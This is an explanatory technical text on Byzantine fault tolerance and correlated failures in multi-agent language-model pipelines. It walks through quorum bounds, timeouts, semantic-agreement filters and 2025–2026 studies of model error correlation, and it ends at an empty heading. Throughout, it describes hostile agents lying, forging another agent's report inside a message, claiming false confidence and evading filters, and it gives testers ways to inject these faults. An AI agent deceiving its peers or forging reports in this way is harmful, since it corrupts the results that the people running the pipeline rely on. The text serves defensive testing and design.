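Three agents are too few to tolerate even one that sends false or inconsistent messages. Suppose the planner in the Øresund pipeline sends a question to researchers A and B, who then compare what they received. A receives a question about the bridge's opening, but B reports receiving one about the end of building work. If B's report is false, A must follow the planner. But A would receive the same messages if B's report were true and the planner had sent two different questions. A cannot tell these cases apart, so it must follow the planner in both. The same reasoning applies to B, so when the planner is the faulty agent, A and B research different questions.

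Adding a third researcher solves the problem. Each researcher sends the question it received to the other two and takes the majority of the three versions. If C misreports its version, A and B still have two correct versions each. If the planner sends different questions, the three researchers report them accurately, so they all compare the same three versions and reach the same result, using a default question if all three differ.

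In general, withstanding f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 agents. If 3f agents were enough, three agents could each simulate f of them and withstand one traitor, which is impossible.

Signatures remove this limit as long as messages arrive on time. If the planner signs each question, B can show A the signed original, and neither can forge one. Lamport and colleagues' protocol for signed messages works with any number of traitors. The Øresund pipeline has neither protection, because its researchers never compare their questions. A tester can expose this by making the planner send A and B different questions and checking whether any later step detects the difference.

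### Why agents need 3f + 1 and a trusted counter needs 2f + 1

The same bound applies when agents vote among themselves and messages can take any length of time. Suppose n agents vote on a year and up to f of them may lie. No agent can insist on hearing from all n, because the liars may stay silent, so each has to be able to decide after n − f matching votes. Two agents may count different groups of n − f voters. These groups share at least

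(n − f) + (n − f) − n = n − 2f

members. If the shared members could all be liars, they could vote for 2000 in one group and 1999 in the other, and the two agents would decide on different years. To include at least one honest voter, the overlap must be larger than f:

n − 2f > f, so n > 3f

If one of four agents lies, any two groups of three share at least two agents, so at least one shared agent is honest. This guarantee fails with three agents, because two groups of two may share only the liar.

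Fewer agents are needed if a single trusted verifier counts the votes, because a faulty agent can't send different votes to different counters. With at most f faulty agents, any f + 1 matching votes include at least one from an honest agent. If all honest agents give the same right answer, 2f + 1 agents are enough, because at least f + 1 of them are honest and their matching votes settle the result.

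The Øresund pipeline's two-vote rule fits this case exactly. Its three researchers can withstand one liar if the verifier counts correctly and the other two both report 2000. If C lies and B mistakenly reports the same wrong year, the false answer gets two votes. The designer would need five researchers and a three-vote rule to withstand both faults. If the researchers had to agree among themselves without a trusted verifier, the pipeline would need four of them to withstand one liar and seven to withstand two.

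*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) also arrives at 2f + 1, but for a doubtful reason. It treats a model's errors as crash faults because they are not malicious, but a mistaken agent sends a wrong vote, while a crashed machine sends nothing. 2f + 1 is enough, even if the errors are malicious, because the vote count is trusted and the agents that are right agree with each other.

### Timeouts

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement in an asynchronous system if even one process may crash. In such a system, messages and computations can take any length of time, so a process cannot tell whether another has crashed or is just slow.

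"Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process" starts its proof from the fact that some starting states leave both decisions possible. From any such undecided state, some order of events includes delivery of the next message due and still leaves both decisions possible. Repeating this step forever produces a run in which every message arrives and every process keeps working, but no process ever decides. The protocol can't guarantee a decision because it must allow for a crash, even if none occurs.

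A timeout avoids this result by adding the assumption that every working agent replies before the deadline. The protocols of Lamport and colleagues need the same assumption because they must detect missing messages. Conventional machines can often meet a known time limit, but a language agent may miss it by reasoning for longer than usual or repeating a failed search.

If the deadline is too short, a slow honest agent counts as faulty. Suppose researcher A misses the deadline while C lies. The verifier then has one vote for each year and cannot answer, although only one agent was hostile. A tester should therefore inject a lie and a delay longer than the timeout in the same run, because testing each fault separately would miss this failure.

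Fischer and colleagues point out that their 1985 impossibility result does not rule out protocols with weaker requirements, such as reaching a decision with probability one. Language models make random choices, but this randomness alone does not give them such a protocol. The result also does not explain why the groups that Berdoz and colleagues tested often ran out of time without agreeing. It applies to asynchronous networks, and the groups' network was synchronous, meaning that messages arrived within a fixed time.

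### What the guarantee assumes about agents

The bounds apply only if the system meets several conditions, and a tester can check each one.

| Condition | How a pipeline can break it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact comparison of values | Two honest agents word the same answer differently | Reword the honest reports and recount the votes |
| Fixed identities | C's message contains the line "Report from A: 1999" | Put a forged report inside a real message |
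| A known limit on f | Honest mistakes add to the number of wrong votes | Add wrong agents until the vote fails |
| Correct agents follow the protocol | An honest agent votes twice or skips a step | Run the protocol with no hostile agents |

Ordinary code that carries messages between agents can record the true sender of each report and count one vote per sender, so a forged line in C's report has no effect on the count. A language model that reads the three reports as one text may still mistake the forged line for A's vote.

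Code can also run most of the protocol. Lamport and colleagues assume that a loyal general carries out his algorithm correctly, but Berdoz and colleagues note that it is unclear how the classical guarantees apply to models that respond to prompts and behave partly at random. If code sends the messages, waits for the quorum and counts the votes, the model only has to supply an answer, so it may still answer incorrectly but cannot miscount the votes.

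The limit on f is harder to guarantee. A designer might allow for one compromised agent in ten, but agents that make honest mistakes also cast wrong votes, and how many do so varies by question. If agents talk before voting, the compromised agent can also persuade others to vote wrongly, as happened in the groups of ten described in the previous section. Collecting sealed votes before any discussion keeps the number of wrong votes closer to the number of agents that were wrong at the start.

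### Agreement and truth

Even when all these conditions hold, honest agents are guaranteed only to agree, and the answer they agree on may be wrong. Lamport and colleagues note that if a faulty radar gives a meaningless reading, their protocol can ensure that every processor uses the same reading, but not that the reading is correct. They recommend using several separate radars when the input is important.

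The researcher agents in the Øresund pipeline are more like radars, which supply readings, than processors, which compute from them, because the answer depends on what the agents find. If A, B and C all read the same page and report 1999, correctly run voting will confirm 1999 however many rounds there are, even if the page is wrong. This can happen without any agent lying or breaking the protocol.

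Lamport and colleagues also argue that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision could be called bad. This is reasonable for a choice between attack and retreat, but not for a factual question. Suppose the correct year is 2000, and three honest agents report it while two report 1999. Two liars can then make 1999 win by four votes to three. A tester should therefore inject liars on questions that already divide the honest agents, because a few false votes do the most harm there.

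### Deciding whether two answers match

Majority voting assumes that all correct processors produce the same output from the same input, so the counter can compare outputs bit by bit. Honest agents may word the same answer differently, for example as "2000", "in the year 2000" and "the year after builders finished", so something has to judge whether the answers match. If a language model does this, it becomes a trusted part of the vote, and its mistakes can merge different answers or split a true majority.

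*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could make this judgment. Its protocol tries to certify that a quorum of agents agrees on a report's meaning as well as its verdict. To compare meanings, a sentence encoder turns each report into a vector (a list of numbers), and the vectors of similar texts should point in similar directions. The protocol accepts reports whose vectors are within 0.65 radians (about 37 degrees) of a central report's vector.

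Honest reports varied too much for this. One in ten was more than 0.992 radians from the honest centre. Xu, Ounis and colleagues then wrote attacks that kept the honest verdict, cited real evidence and corrupted only the reasoning. About 90% of the more evasive attacks fell within the limit, so an attacker needed to change a report's meaning by less than honest reports already varied.

The comparison was repeated on 50 tasks with 200 attacks and 400 honest reports. With each filter set to reject 5% of honest reports, the encoder filter caught between 0% and 8% of the attacks, depending on the type of attack. A simpler filter, which checked how closely each report's wording matched the others', caught 38% to 80%.

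A stricter output format helped more than a better encoder would have. It reduced the spread of honest reports about twentyfold while leaving the attacks just as far from them, so the attacks stood out. In the Øresund pipeline, each researcher could fill in separate fields for the event, the year and the supporting sentence. Code could then compare the years exactly and reject a report that dates the end of building work. A year field alone would make votes easy to count but hide whether two agents were dating the same event.

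Xu, Ounis and colleagues also found an attack that defeats their own protocol. Their example has two dishonest agents among ten, which is within the classical bound on faulty agents. Five honest agents find the evidence for a claim insufficient, and three find the claim supported. The two dishonest agents vote "supported", creating a five-five tie that the published tie-break rule resolves in favour of "supported". Those five votes are enough for a quorum, so the protocol certifies the verdict that most honest agents rejected.

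Refusing to certify ties removed the problem. It reduced the share of rounds that reached a decision by two percentage points in the test where liars voted without seeing the honest votes, and did not reduce it where they saw those votes first. A tester should include tied votes and give the hostile agents the tie-break rule, since a real attacker may have read it.

### Groups that may fail together

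Using a single number f treats every set of f agents as equally likely to fail. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) replaces f with a list of fail-prone sets, which are groups of servers that may fail together. It assumes that one of these sets contains all the faulty servers. It suggests, for example, that servers with identical hardware and software may be vulnerable to the same break-in. For agents, a fail-prone set could be all those that run models from one family.

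Malkhi and Reiter designed their quorums for replicated storage, where a client writes a value to one quorum of servers and another client later reads it from a different quorum. In a pipeline, several agents could each keep a copy of the team's confirmed findings this way.

The required number of agents depends on whether the data are self-verifying, meaning that a reader can detect any alteration. A signed record is an example. A faulty agent can withhold it or supply an old version but cannot change it unnoticed. To find the condition, call the fail-prone sets B₁, B₂ and so on:

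1. The system must keep working if all of B₁ stops replying, so the agents outside B₁ must be able to form a quorum. The same goes for those outside B₂.
2. The overlap between these two quorums consists of the agents outside both B₁ and B₂.
3. At least one agent in the overlap must be honest and pass on the latest record, even if the faulty agents are those in a third set, B₃.

Self-verifying data therefore need a system in which no three fail-prone sets together cover all the agents.

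With unverified data, faulty agents can also invent a record, so the reader has to identify the true record by which agents return it. If all the honest agents in the overlap belonged to a single fail-prone set B₄, the reader could not rule out that they were the faulty ones. Unverified data therefore need a system in which no four fail-prone sets cover all the agents.

Suppose any one model family may fail as a whole and each family supplies three agents:

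| Agents | Families | Self-verifying data | Unverified data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | Fails: three families cover everyone | Fails |
| 12 | 4 | Passes: three families leave three agents | Fails: four families cover everyone |
| 15 | 5 | Passes | Passes: four families leave three agents |

Adding more agents from the same families doesn't change these results. Ninety agents from three families fail both tests, but four agents from four families pass the test for self-verifying data.

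Adding agents to each family helps if one unrelated agent may fail along with a family. In that case, each fail-prone set contains a whole family and any one agent from outside it. With four families of three, three such sets can cover three whole families and all three agents in the fourth, so the system fails even for self-verifying data. With four families of four, any three such sets leave at least one agent uncovered.

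If any f agents may fail, whatever their family, the conditions become minimum sizes. The next table compares these sizes with those for votes.

| Task | Minimum number of agents | For f = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted counter takes votes, and all honest agents give the same right answer | 2f + 1 | 5 |
| Agents agree among themselves without signatures | 3f + 1 | 7 |
| Agents store self-verifying data | 3f + 1 | 7 |
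| Agents store unverified data | 4f + 1 | 9 |
| Agents store unverified data, and the reader takes the most common value | 5f | 10 |

The last row applies when readers do not know which sets are fail-prone and can only count replies. The storage figures are for Malkhi and Reiter's protocols, which assume no limit on message delays. Later designs need fewer servers.

Signatures let the other agents prove that C wrote a report and that nobody altered it, but C can still sign a report that gives the wrong year, 1999. The tests also depend on the designer listing the right fail-prone sets. Models from different companies may share training data or rely on the same search service, so their families may not be separate fail-prone sets. A tester can check the design by making every agent in one family return the same wrong record at once, which random single faults would almost never do.

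### The claim to tolerate six bad agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (November 2025) that their method worked with six Byzantine agents out of seven, while the classical bound allows two.

The method gives more weight to confident agents. Each agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The system then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence among its supporters, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties. One version asks each model to state its confidence. The other trains a classifier to estimate whether a model's answer is right from the model's internal activity.

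The "Byzantine" agents were weaker models answering as well as they could. In the version with stated confidence, one GPT-4o mini agent worked with six GPT-3.5 Turbo agents. In the other, one Llama 3.1 8B agent worked with six Llama 3 8B agents. For each task, Zheng and colleagues chose ten questions that the stronger model answered well and the weaker one answered badly. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and XSTest, which checks whether models can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game.

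The table gives the ranges across seven network layouts.

| Source of confidence | Task | Agents right before the exchange | Group answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | GSM8K | 59–70% | 90–100% |
| Stated by the model | XSTest | 17–31% | 20–40% |
| Internal activity | GSM8K | 14% | 100% |
| Internal activity | XSTest | 14% | 100% |

In the first row, most of the agents were right before they exchanged anything. Even at 59%, about four of the seven had the right answer, so the six supposedly malicious agents must have been right more than half the time on average. A plain majority vote could have done well there too.

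The method with stated confidence did badly on XSTest, where most agents gave wrong answers at first. The exchange lowered the agents' average accuracy in three of the seven layouts. Zheng and colleagues gave weaker models the same role in a larger test with 14 bad agents out of 15, and the group answered 40% to 50% of XSTest questions correctly.

The perfect scores in the last two rows come from a harder case, since only one agent in seven started with the right answer. But each score is based on ten questions, and a system that answers all ten correctly could still have a true failure rate of about 26%, even on questions chosen in the same way.

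This is consistent with the classical bound, which covers any behaviour by the faulty agents, including the most harmful. Suppose six agents report 1999, one reports 2000, and all seven claim complete confidence. The six may be liars and the seventh honest, or the seventh may be the only liar. A system that sees only these messages must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by using a signal that separated good agents from bad ones and that the bad ones did not try to fake.

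That signal is valuable if the operator runs all the models and can inspect their internal activity, but much weaker if a hostile party runs one of them. Lee and colleagues object that a liar can also lie about its confidence. Under Zheng and colleagues' rule, six honest agents that report 2000 with an average confidence of 0.95 lose to one liar that reports 1999 with a confidence of 1. The method can therefore fail with one hostile agent in seven, although the classical bound allows two hostile agents in a group that size.

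### Letting the receiver judge

Lee and colleagues proposed an alternative in May 2026 that ignores the sender's stated confidence. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer. In every round, it then takes three steps:

1. It scores each neighbour's answer itself.
2. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
3. It reads the remaining answers and either revises its own or keeps it.

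F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours that any agent is expected to have. Because agents may discard F messages, the network needs enough links for information to keep spreading. Lee and colleagues require the network to be (F + 1)-robust, meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. After discarding F messages, that agent still has at least one message from outside its group.

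Tests compared receiver-side scoring with Zheng and colleagues' confidence-weighted voting, which weights each vote by the confidence the agent states. The lying agents always claimed a confidence of 1. In one test, four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three liars answered competition mathematics problems from HMMT-25. The honest agents started with perfect accuracy, which fell to 10% with confidence-weighted voting and to 93% with receiver-side scoring.

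The new method therefore limited the damage but did not improve on agents working alone in that test. It helped more on the easier MATH-500 set with two small Qwen models, where accuracy rose from 68% to 71–72% for the stronger honest agents and from 42–44% to 55–60% for the weaker ones. Seven agents and six rounds require 91 model calls, compared with seven if each agent answers once.

The mathematical guarantee is that every answer left after the filter scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. It doesn't ensure that those answers are true, so the filter keeps a false answer if the receiving agent scores it highly. Lee and colleagues also warn that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and stay wrong. The lying agents in their tests replayed answers from weak models and did not argue for them, so the tests show little about persuasive attackers.

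### Coordinating without a leader

In many Byzantine protocols, a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. A bad leader can waste a round, which causes a long delay when each round involves slow model calls. The group may also accept a mediocre proposal when another agent has a better one. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, July 2025) describes a system without a leader.

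Worker agents answer the question separately. Evaluator agents then score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as factual and logical consistency. For each answer, the system combines the evaluators' scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to those scores. A few extreme scores move this point much less than they would an average. The system selects the answer with the best combined score. The design assumes an honest majority among both workers and evaluators, and a known limit on message delays.

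On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, the system was right 71% of the time. Jo and Park give 64% for a protocol that needs two-thirds of the votes and 50% for one that needs a simple majority, but they did not run either protocol. They assumed that the first would accept an answer ranked about a third of the way down the list, and the second an answer halfway down. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of choosing the top-ranked answer over a lower-ranked one, but it does not measure the advantage of working without a leader.

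A resilience test used one question with eight honest evaluators and added hostile ones that gave full marks to a bad worker and zero to everyone else. The system chose a correct answer with up to six hostile evaluators. With seven, still a minority of the fifteen, it chose the bad worker's answer.

The bad workers' answers were also easy to spot, because they contained advertisements and altered numbers. Even the honest evaluators had trouble with ordinary mistakes. In the same example, with one hostile evaluator, a wrong answer received a combined score of 83.0, while two correct answers received 80.4 and 55.6. A stricter test would have the bad workers submit plausible wrong answers, such as 1999 for the Øresund Bridge. It would measure how often honest evaluators prefer those answers, and only then add hostile evaluators.

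## Measuring whether agents fail together

A designer can list fail-prone sets, but only measurement shows how often agents fail together. The standard test comes from research on ordinary software, where engineers studied whether programs written by different people fail on the same inputs.

### The independence test

In N-version programming, several people write programs from one specification without working together. All the programs run on every input, and the output that most of them produce counts as correct. The method relies on independently developed programs also failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program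 passed 200 test cases and then ran on a million random inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

The prediction for independent programs needs only each program's own failure rate. If program i fails on a share pᵢ of the inputs, the chances that no program fails on a given input and that exactly one fails are

P₀ = ∏ (1 − pᵢ)

P₁ = Σ pᵢ ∏ (1 − pⱼ), where j runs over all the other programs

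The chance that two or more fail is then Pₘ = 1 − P₀ − P₁, so over T inputs the expected number of coincident failures is μ = T × Pₘ. If K is the number the tester actually finds, the excess in standard deviations is

z = (K − μ) / √(μ(1 − Pₘ))

Knight and Leveson rejected independence if z was above 2.576, the usual threshold for 99% confidence.

The same test works for researchers A, B and C in the Øresund pipeline. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of 1,000 questions. If they fail independently, two or more should be wrong on about 28 questions. If the tester finds 44, z is about 3.1, which is strong evidence that they fail together. With only 200 questions and the same rates, the tester would expect about six such questions and find about nine, so z would be about 1.4 and the test would be inconclusive.

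The tester should also count how often two researchers give the same wrong answer, because only matching wrong answers pass the verifier.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee explained why separately written programs fail together in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of multiversion software* (1985). They started from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Even if two programs fail independently on each particular input, their joint failure rate over all inputs is

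P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the independence test's prediction. The second is never negative and is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

Suppose research agents are wrong on 1% of questions on average. If every question is equally hard, two agents are both wrong on 0.01% of questions. Now suppose instead that 2% of questions are as misleading as the Øresund one, and agents get half of those wrong and all the others right. The average is still 1%, but both agents are wrong on 0.5% of questions, 50 times as many. A high z therefore does not show that agents copied or influenced each other. Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen, in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, measured θ directly from more than six thousand programs written to one specification.

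Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory to programs developed with different methods. If an input's difficulty is θ₁ under one method and θ₂ under another, the joint failure rate is the product of the two average difficulties plus the covariance of θ₁ and θ₂. When the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This is the theoretical case for building a panel from different models or sources.

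Testing can also reduce diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike. Likewise, tuning the prompts of agents A, B and C on the same test questions may leave all three with the same weaknesses.

### The test repeated with coding agents

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents instead of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. The 23 models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all weaker than today's best models. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 test cases. Of the rest, 12 combinations never produced the required program, five programs crashed immediately and four gave a wrong output.

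On the million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, but two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs. If the programs failed independently, about 115 such coincidences would be expected (z = 29). One very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounts for about 85 of those 115, so the overall comparison understates how strongly failures are correlated. Among the 13 Pascal programs, Ron and colleagues found 419 coincidences, compared with 2.7 expected under independence.

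In 210 pairs of programs, both programs failed at least once. In 121 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of the 121, they came from different coding tools. Changing the tool or the language did not prevent identical failures.

Most of these coincidences came from one geometric mistake. It appeared mainly in two of the specification's 15 conditions, both of which test whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost on a straight line, the circle through them is much larger than the smallest one that would cover them, so the program incorrectly calculates that they do not fit.

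Majority voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues simulated it for all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. No failures occurred in 56% of single programs and 68% of groups.

Voting protected well against mistakes made by only one program. Most of the fall in the mean came from outvoting the program with 10,469 failures, since the other 47 programs averaged only 173. Voting protected poorly against the geometric mistake, because it could not remove the mistake when two members of a group had made it. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs all failing on the same 419 inputs. In that case, 5,406 groups of three would include at least two of the 18, which is close to the 5,452 groups that failed at least once. No group failed more than 419 times.

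The experiment used one specification and one program per combination, so other tasks may produce more or less overlap. The experiment also shows that selecting a good version in advance can be hard. All 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex tool that passed the 200 test cases then handled the million inputs without a failure, but those 200 cases could not distinguish them from the other 37 programs.

### The effective number of votes

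A coincidence count shows that agents fail together, but a designer may also want to know how much information a panel provides. Write each agent's error on a question as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose k agents have equal error rates, and φ is the mean correlation between their errors. If a single error has variance v, the average of the k errors has variance

(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ)

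The average of n independent errors would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A group of k agents counts as k votes when φ = 0 and as one vote when φ = 1. The formula has the same form as the correction for repeated runs of one task.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it in May to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

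9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes

Five judges were worth 1.96 independent votes on average. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best single member, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On three other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. A user could not have just replaced the panel with its best member, because identifying that member requires knowing the right answers. The best member also varied by dataset, and on one of the other three it was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

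Unanimous agreement was also weak evidence that the judges were right, since they were wrong on 29 of the 319 pairs (9.1%) on which all nine agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, which lowered the panel's value to that of 1.94 independent votes.

Part of the correlation may come from how Kohli defined an error. When people disagree about a pair of sentences, several models may choose the same defensible minority answer and all count as wrong. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

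The effective number of votes measures how much the average error varies, not how accurate the agents are. A panel with two effective votes may consist of excellent or terrible judges. The measure also doesn't distinguish between two agents giving the same wrong answer and two agents giving different wrong answers.

### When every agent is wrong

The co-failure rate, β, is the share of questions that every agent in a group gets wrong. Any method that picks one of the agents' answers, such as a vote or a rule that sends each question to one agent, will also get those questions wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β.

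Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that pairwise correlations cannot reveal this rate for three or more agents. Here is an example with four questions, where × marks a wrong answer:

| Question | Case 1: A | B | C | Case 2: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × | × | × | × | × | |
| 2 | × | | | × | | × |
| 3 | | × | | | × | × |
| 4 | | | × | | | |

In both cases, each agent is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one. The correlation between any two agents is therefore zero, and the formula gives three full votes for both panels. But the co-failure rate is 25% in case 1 and 0% in case 2.

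The co-failure rate can also mislead. Case 2 has no question that every agent gets wrong, but a majority vote is wrong on three questions there and on only one in case 1. If a pipeline uses a vote, the tester should count how often a majority of its agents is wrong. The co-failure rate shows how much the pipeline could gain from a better way of choosing among the answers.

In June, Chen measured the co-failure rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong, across 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On open-ended mathematics questions, all 67 were wrong on 17 of 330, or 5.2%. The best single model scored 83.6%, so choosing a correct answer whenever any model gave one could have added at most 11.2 points. A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted a co-failure rate of only 2.3%. The error in such predictions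 grew with the number of language models, from none for two to a factor of about 2.5 for 67 with the simplest version of the statistical model.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, used the same kind of model to prove that positively correlated panels have an error floor, however many models vote and however well the system combines their votes. Chen's results suggest that real floors can be higher than pairwise correlations imply.

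The answer format made a large difference. On multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right on all 130 questions. When Chen removed the answer options from questions in the same set, no model was right on 10 of 79. Guessing would produce this difference, because at least one of 52 models guessing among four options is almost certain to be right. A multiple-choice test therefore can't reliably show that agents that write free answers fail separately.

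These rates are uncertain because they are based on 17 and 10 questions. The 95% interval for the mathematics questions is 3.0% to 8.1%. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong, so it is worth checking by hand any question that every model appears to get wrong.

### Copies, families and mixtures of models

By Littlewood and Miller's reasoning, a mixed panel should do better than copies of one model if the models find different questions hard. Three more studies from 2026 bear on this:

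- Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems.
- Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models to estimate quantities that nobody could look up exactly.
- Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether pairs of 15 open models accepted the same false claims. The figures below come from simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity.

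| Study | Measure | More alike | More different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Error correlation | 0.91 (same model) | 0.59 (different models) |
| Chen | Error correlation | 0.80 (same model) | 0.42 (different models) |
| Kohli | Error correlation | 0.44 (same family) | 0.39 (different families) |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Error correlation | 0.36 (same family) | 0.26 (different families) |
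| Nogueira and colleagues | Share of the possible gain from a vote of three | 27% (same model) | 44% (different models) |

The last row compares the actual gain from voting with the gain that independent failures would give. Replacing copies of one model with different models made a large difference in all three studies that tried it. Choosing those models from several companies instead of one added much less. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

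Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment shows why copies help so little. Teams of thirty copies reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question. The copies' random deviations cancelled out, but the model's typical error on each question remained because every copy shared it. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Three rounds of debate made team members agree far more closely but left the shared error almost unchanged.

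Capable models may share more mistakes than weak ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of more than 350 models, all now old. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate pairs agreed on more errors, even when the two models came from different companies and had different architectures. This may be because accurate models mostly miss questions with one very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in programs, where the tests that stronger models failed overlapped less with those that other models failed. The trend may therefore depend on the task and the measure.

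A lower correlation does not always mean many fewer shared errors. If two agents accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Part of the benefit of using diverse models can disappear if the added model is less accurate. Suppose two agents each have an error rate of 20%, and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36. They then err together 9.8% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, pairs from different families accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from one family. With another type of classifier, pairs from one family had the lower rate.

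The same trade-off explains why mixtures rarely beat their best member. None of Fortuna and Bertalanič's 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team made up only of copies of its best model. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the most reliable pairing of models reached 97%, and one of its members alone reached 98%. Chen found that mixing helps when the models are about equally accurate. A vote among three such models beat a vote among three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. A mixed panel may also be worth having because it protects against outages, which a single agent cannot do.

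Designers can choose models for their diversity instead of relying on company names. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how well a program could compress their answers to chat prompts together. Answers with similar patterns of text compress better together than apart. Tieman and Markou adjusted this measure for length and character frequencies, then picked the most diverse panels from all 501,942 possible groups of five.

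On ten unrelated benchmarks, majority votes of these panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for randomly chosen panels of equal accuracy. They also gave slightly more right answers (72.4 against 71.6). With this measure held constant, greater differences in meaning between the models' answers did not predict fewer shared errors. Choosing panels for diversity thus removed about one wrong answer in ten, which is useful but leaves the models' errors far from independent.

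Without an answer key, a tester can still find some shared errors by asking agents about a claim and its opposite. If two agents each accept both "the bridge opened before 2000" and "the bridge opened in 2000 or later", they share an error, because one of those claims is false. In three of Gorbett and colleagues' datasets, such contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted. The models gave yes-or-no answers, which were corrected for their tendency to say yes. The method misses shared errors when agents accept a false claim and reject its opposite, as they would after reading the same false page.

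### The effect of a common cause

A common cause sets a limit that adding agents cannot overcome. Suppose each agent is wrong on 10% of questions. On three of those ten points, a common cause makes all the agents wrong at once. The remaining seven points are each agent's own errors, so on the other 97% of questions each agent errs independently with probability 0.07/0.97, or about 7.2%. Call this probability a. A majority of three is wrong with probability

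0.03 + 0.97 × (3a² − 2a³) ≈ 4.4%

The table compares this with equally accurate agents that are fully independent. It assumes yes-or-no questions, so any two wrong answers to the same question match.

| Number of agents | Majority wrong if independent | Majority wrong with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 3.0% |

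The correlation between two agents' errors in this example is only 0.28, lower than in Kohli's panel. With five agents, halving each agent's own errors would reduce the majority's error rate from 3.3% to 3.0%, while halving the common cause would reduce it to 1.8%. Once a panel has a few members, finding and removing common causes reduces the majority's errors more than adding or improving agents.

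### Injecting a common cause

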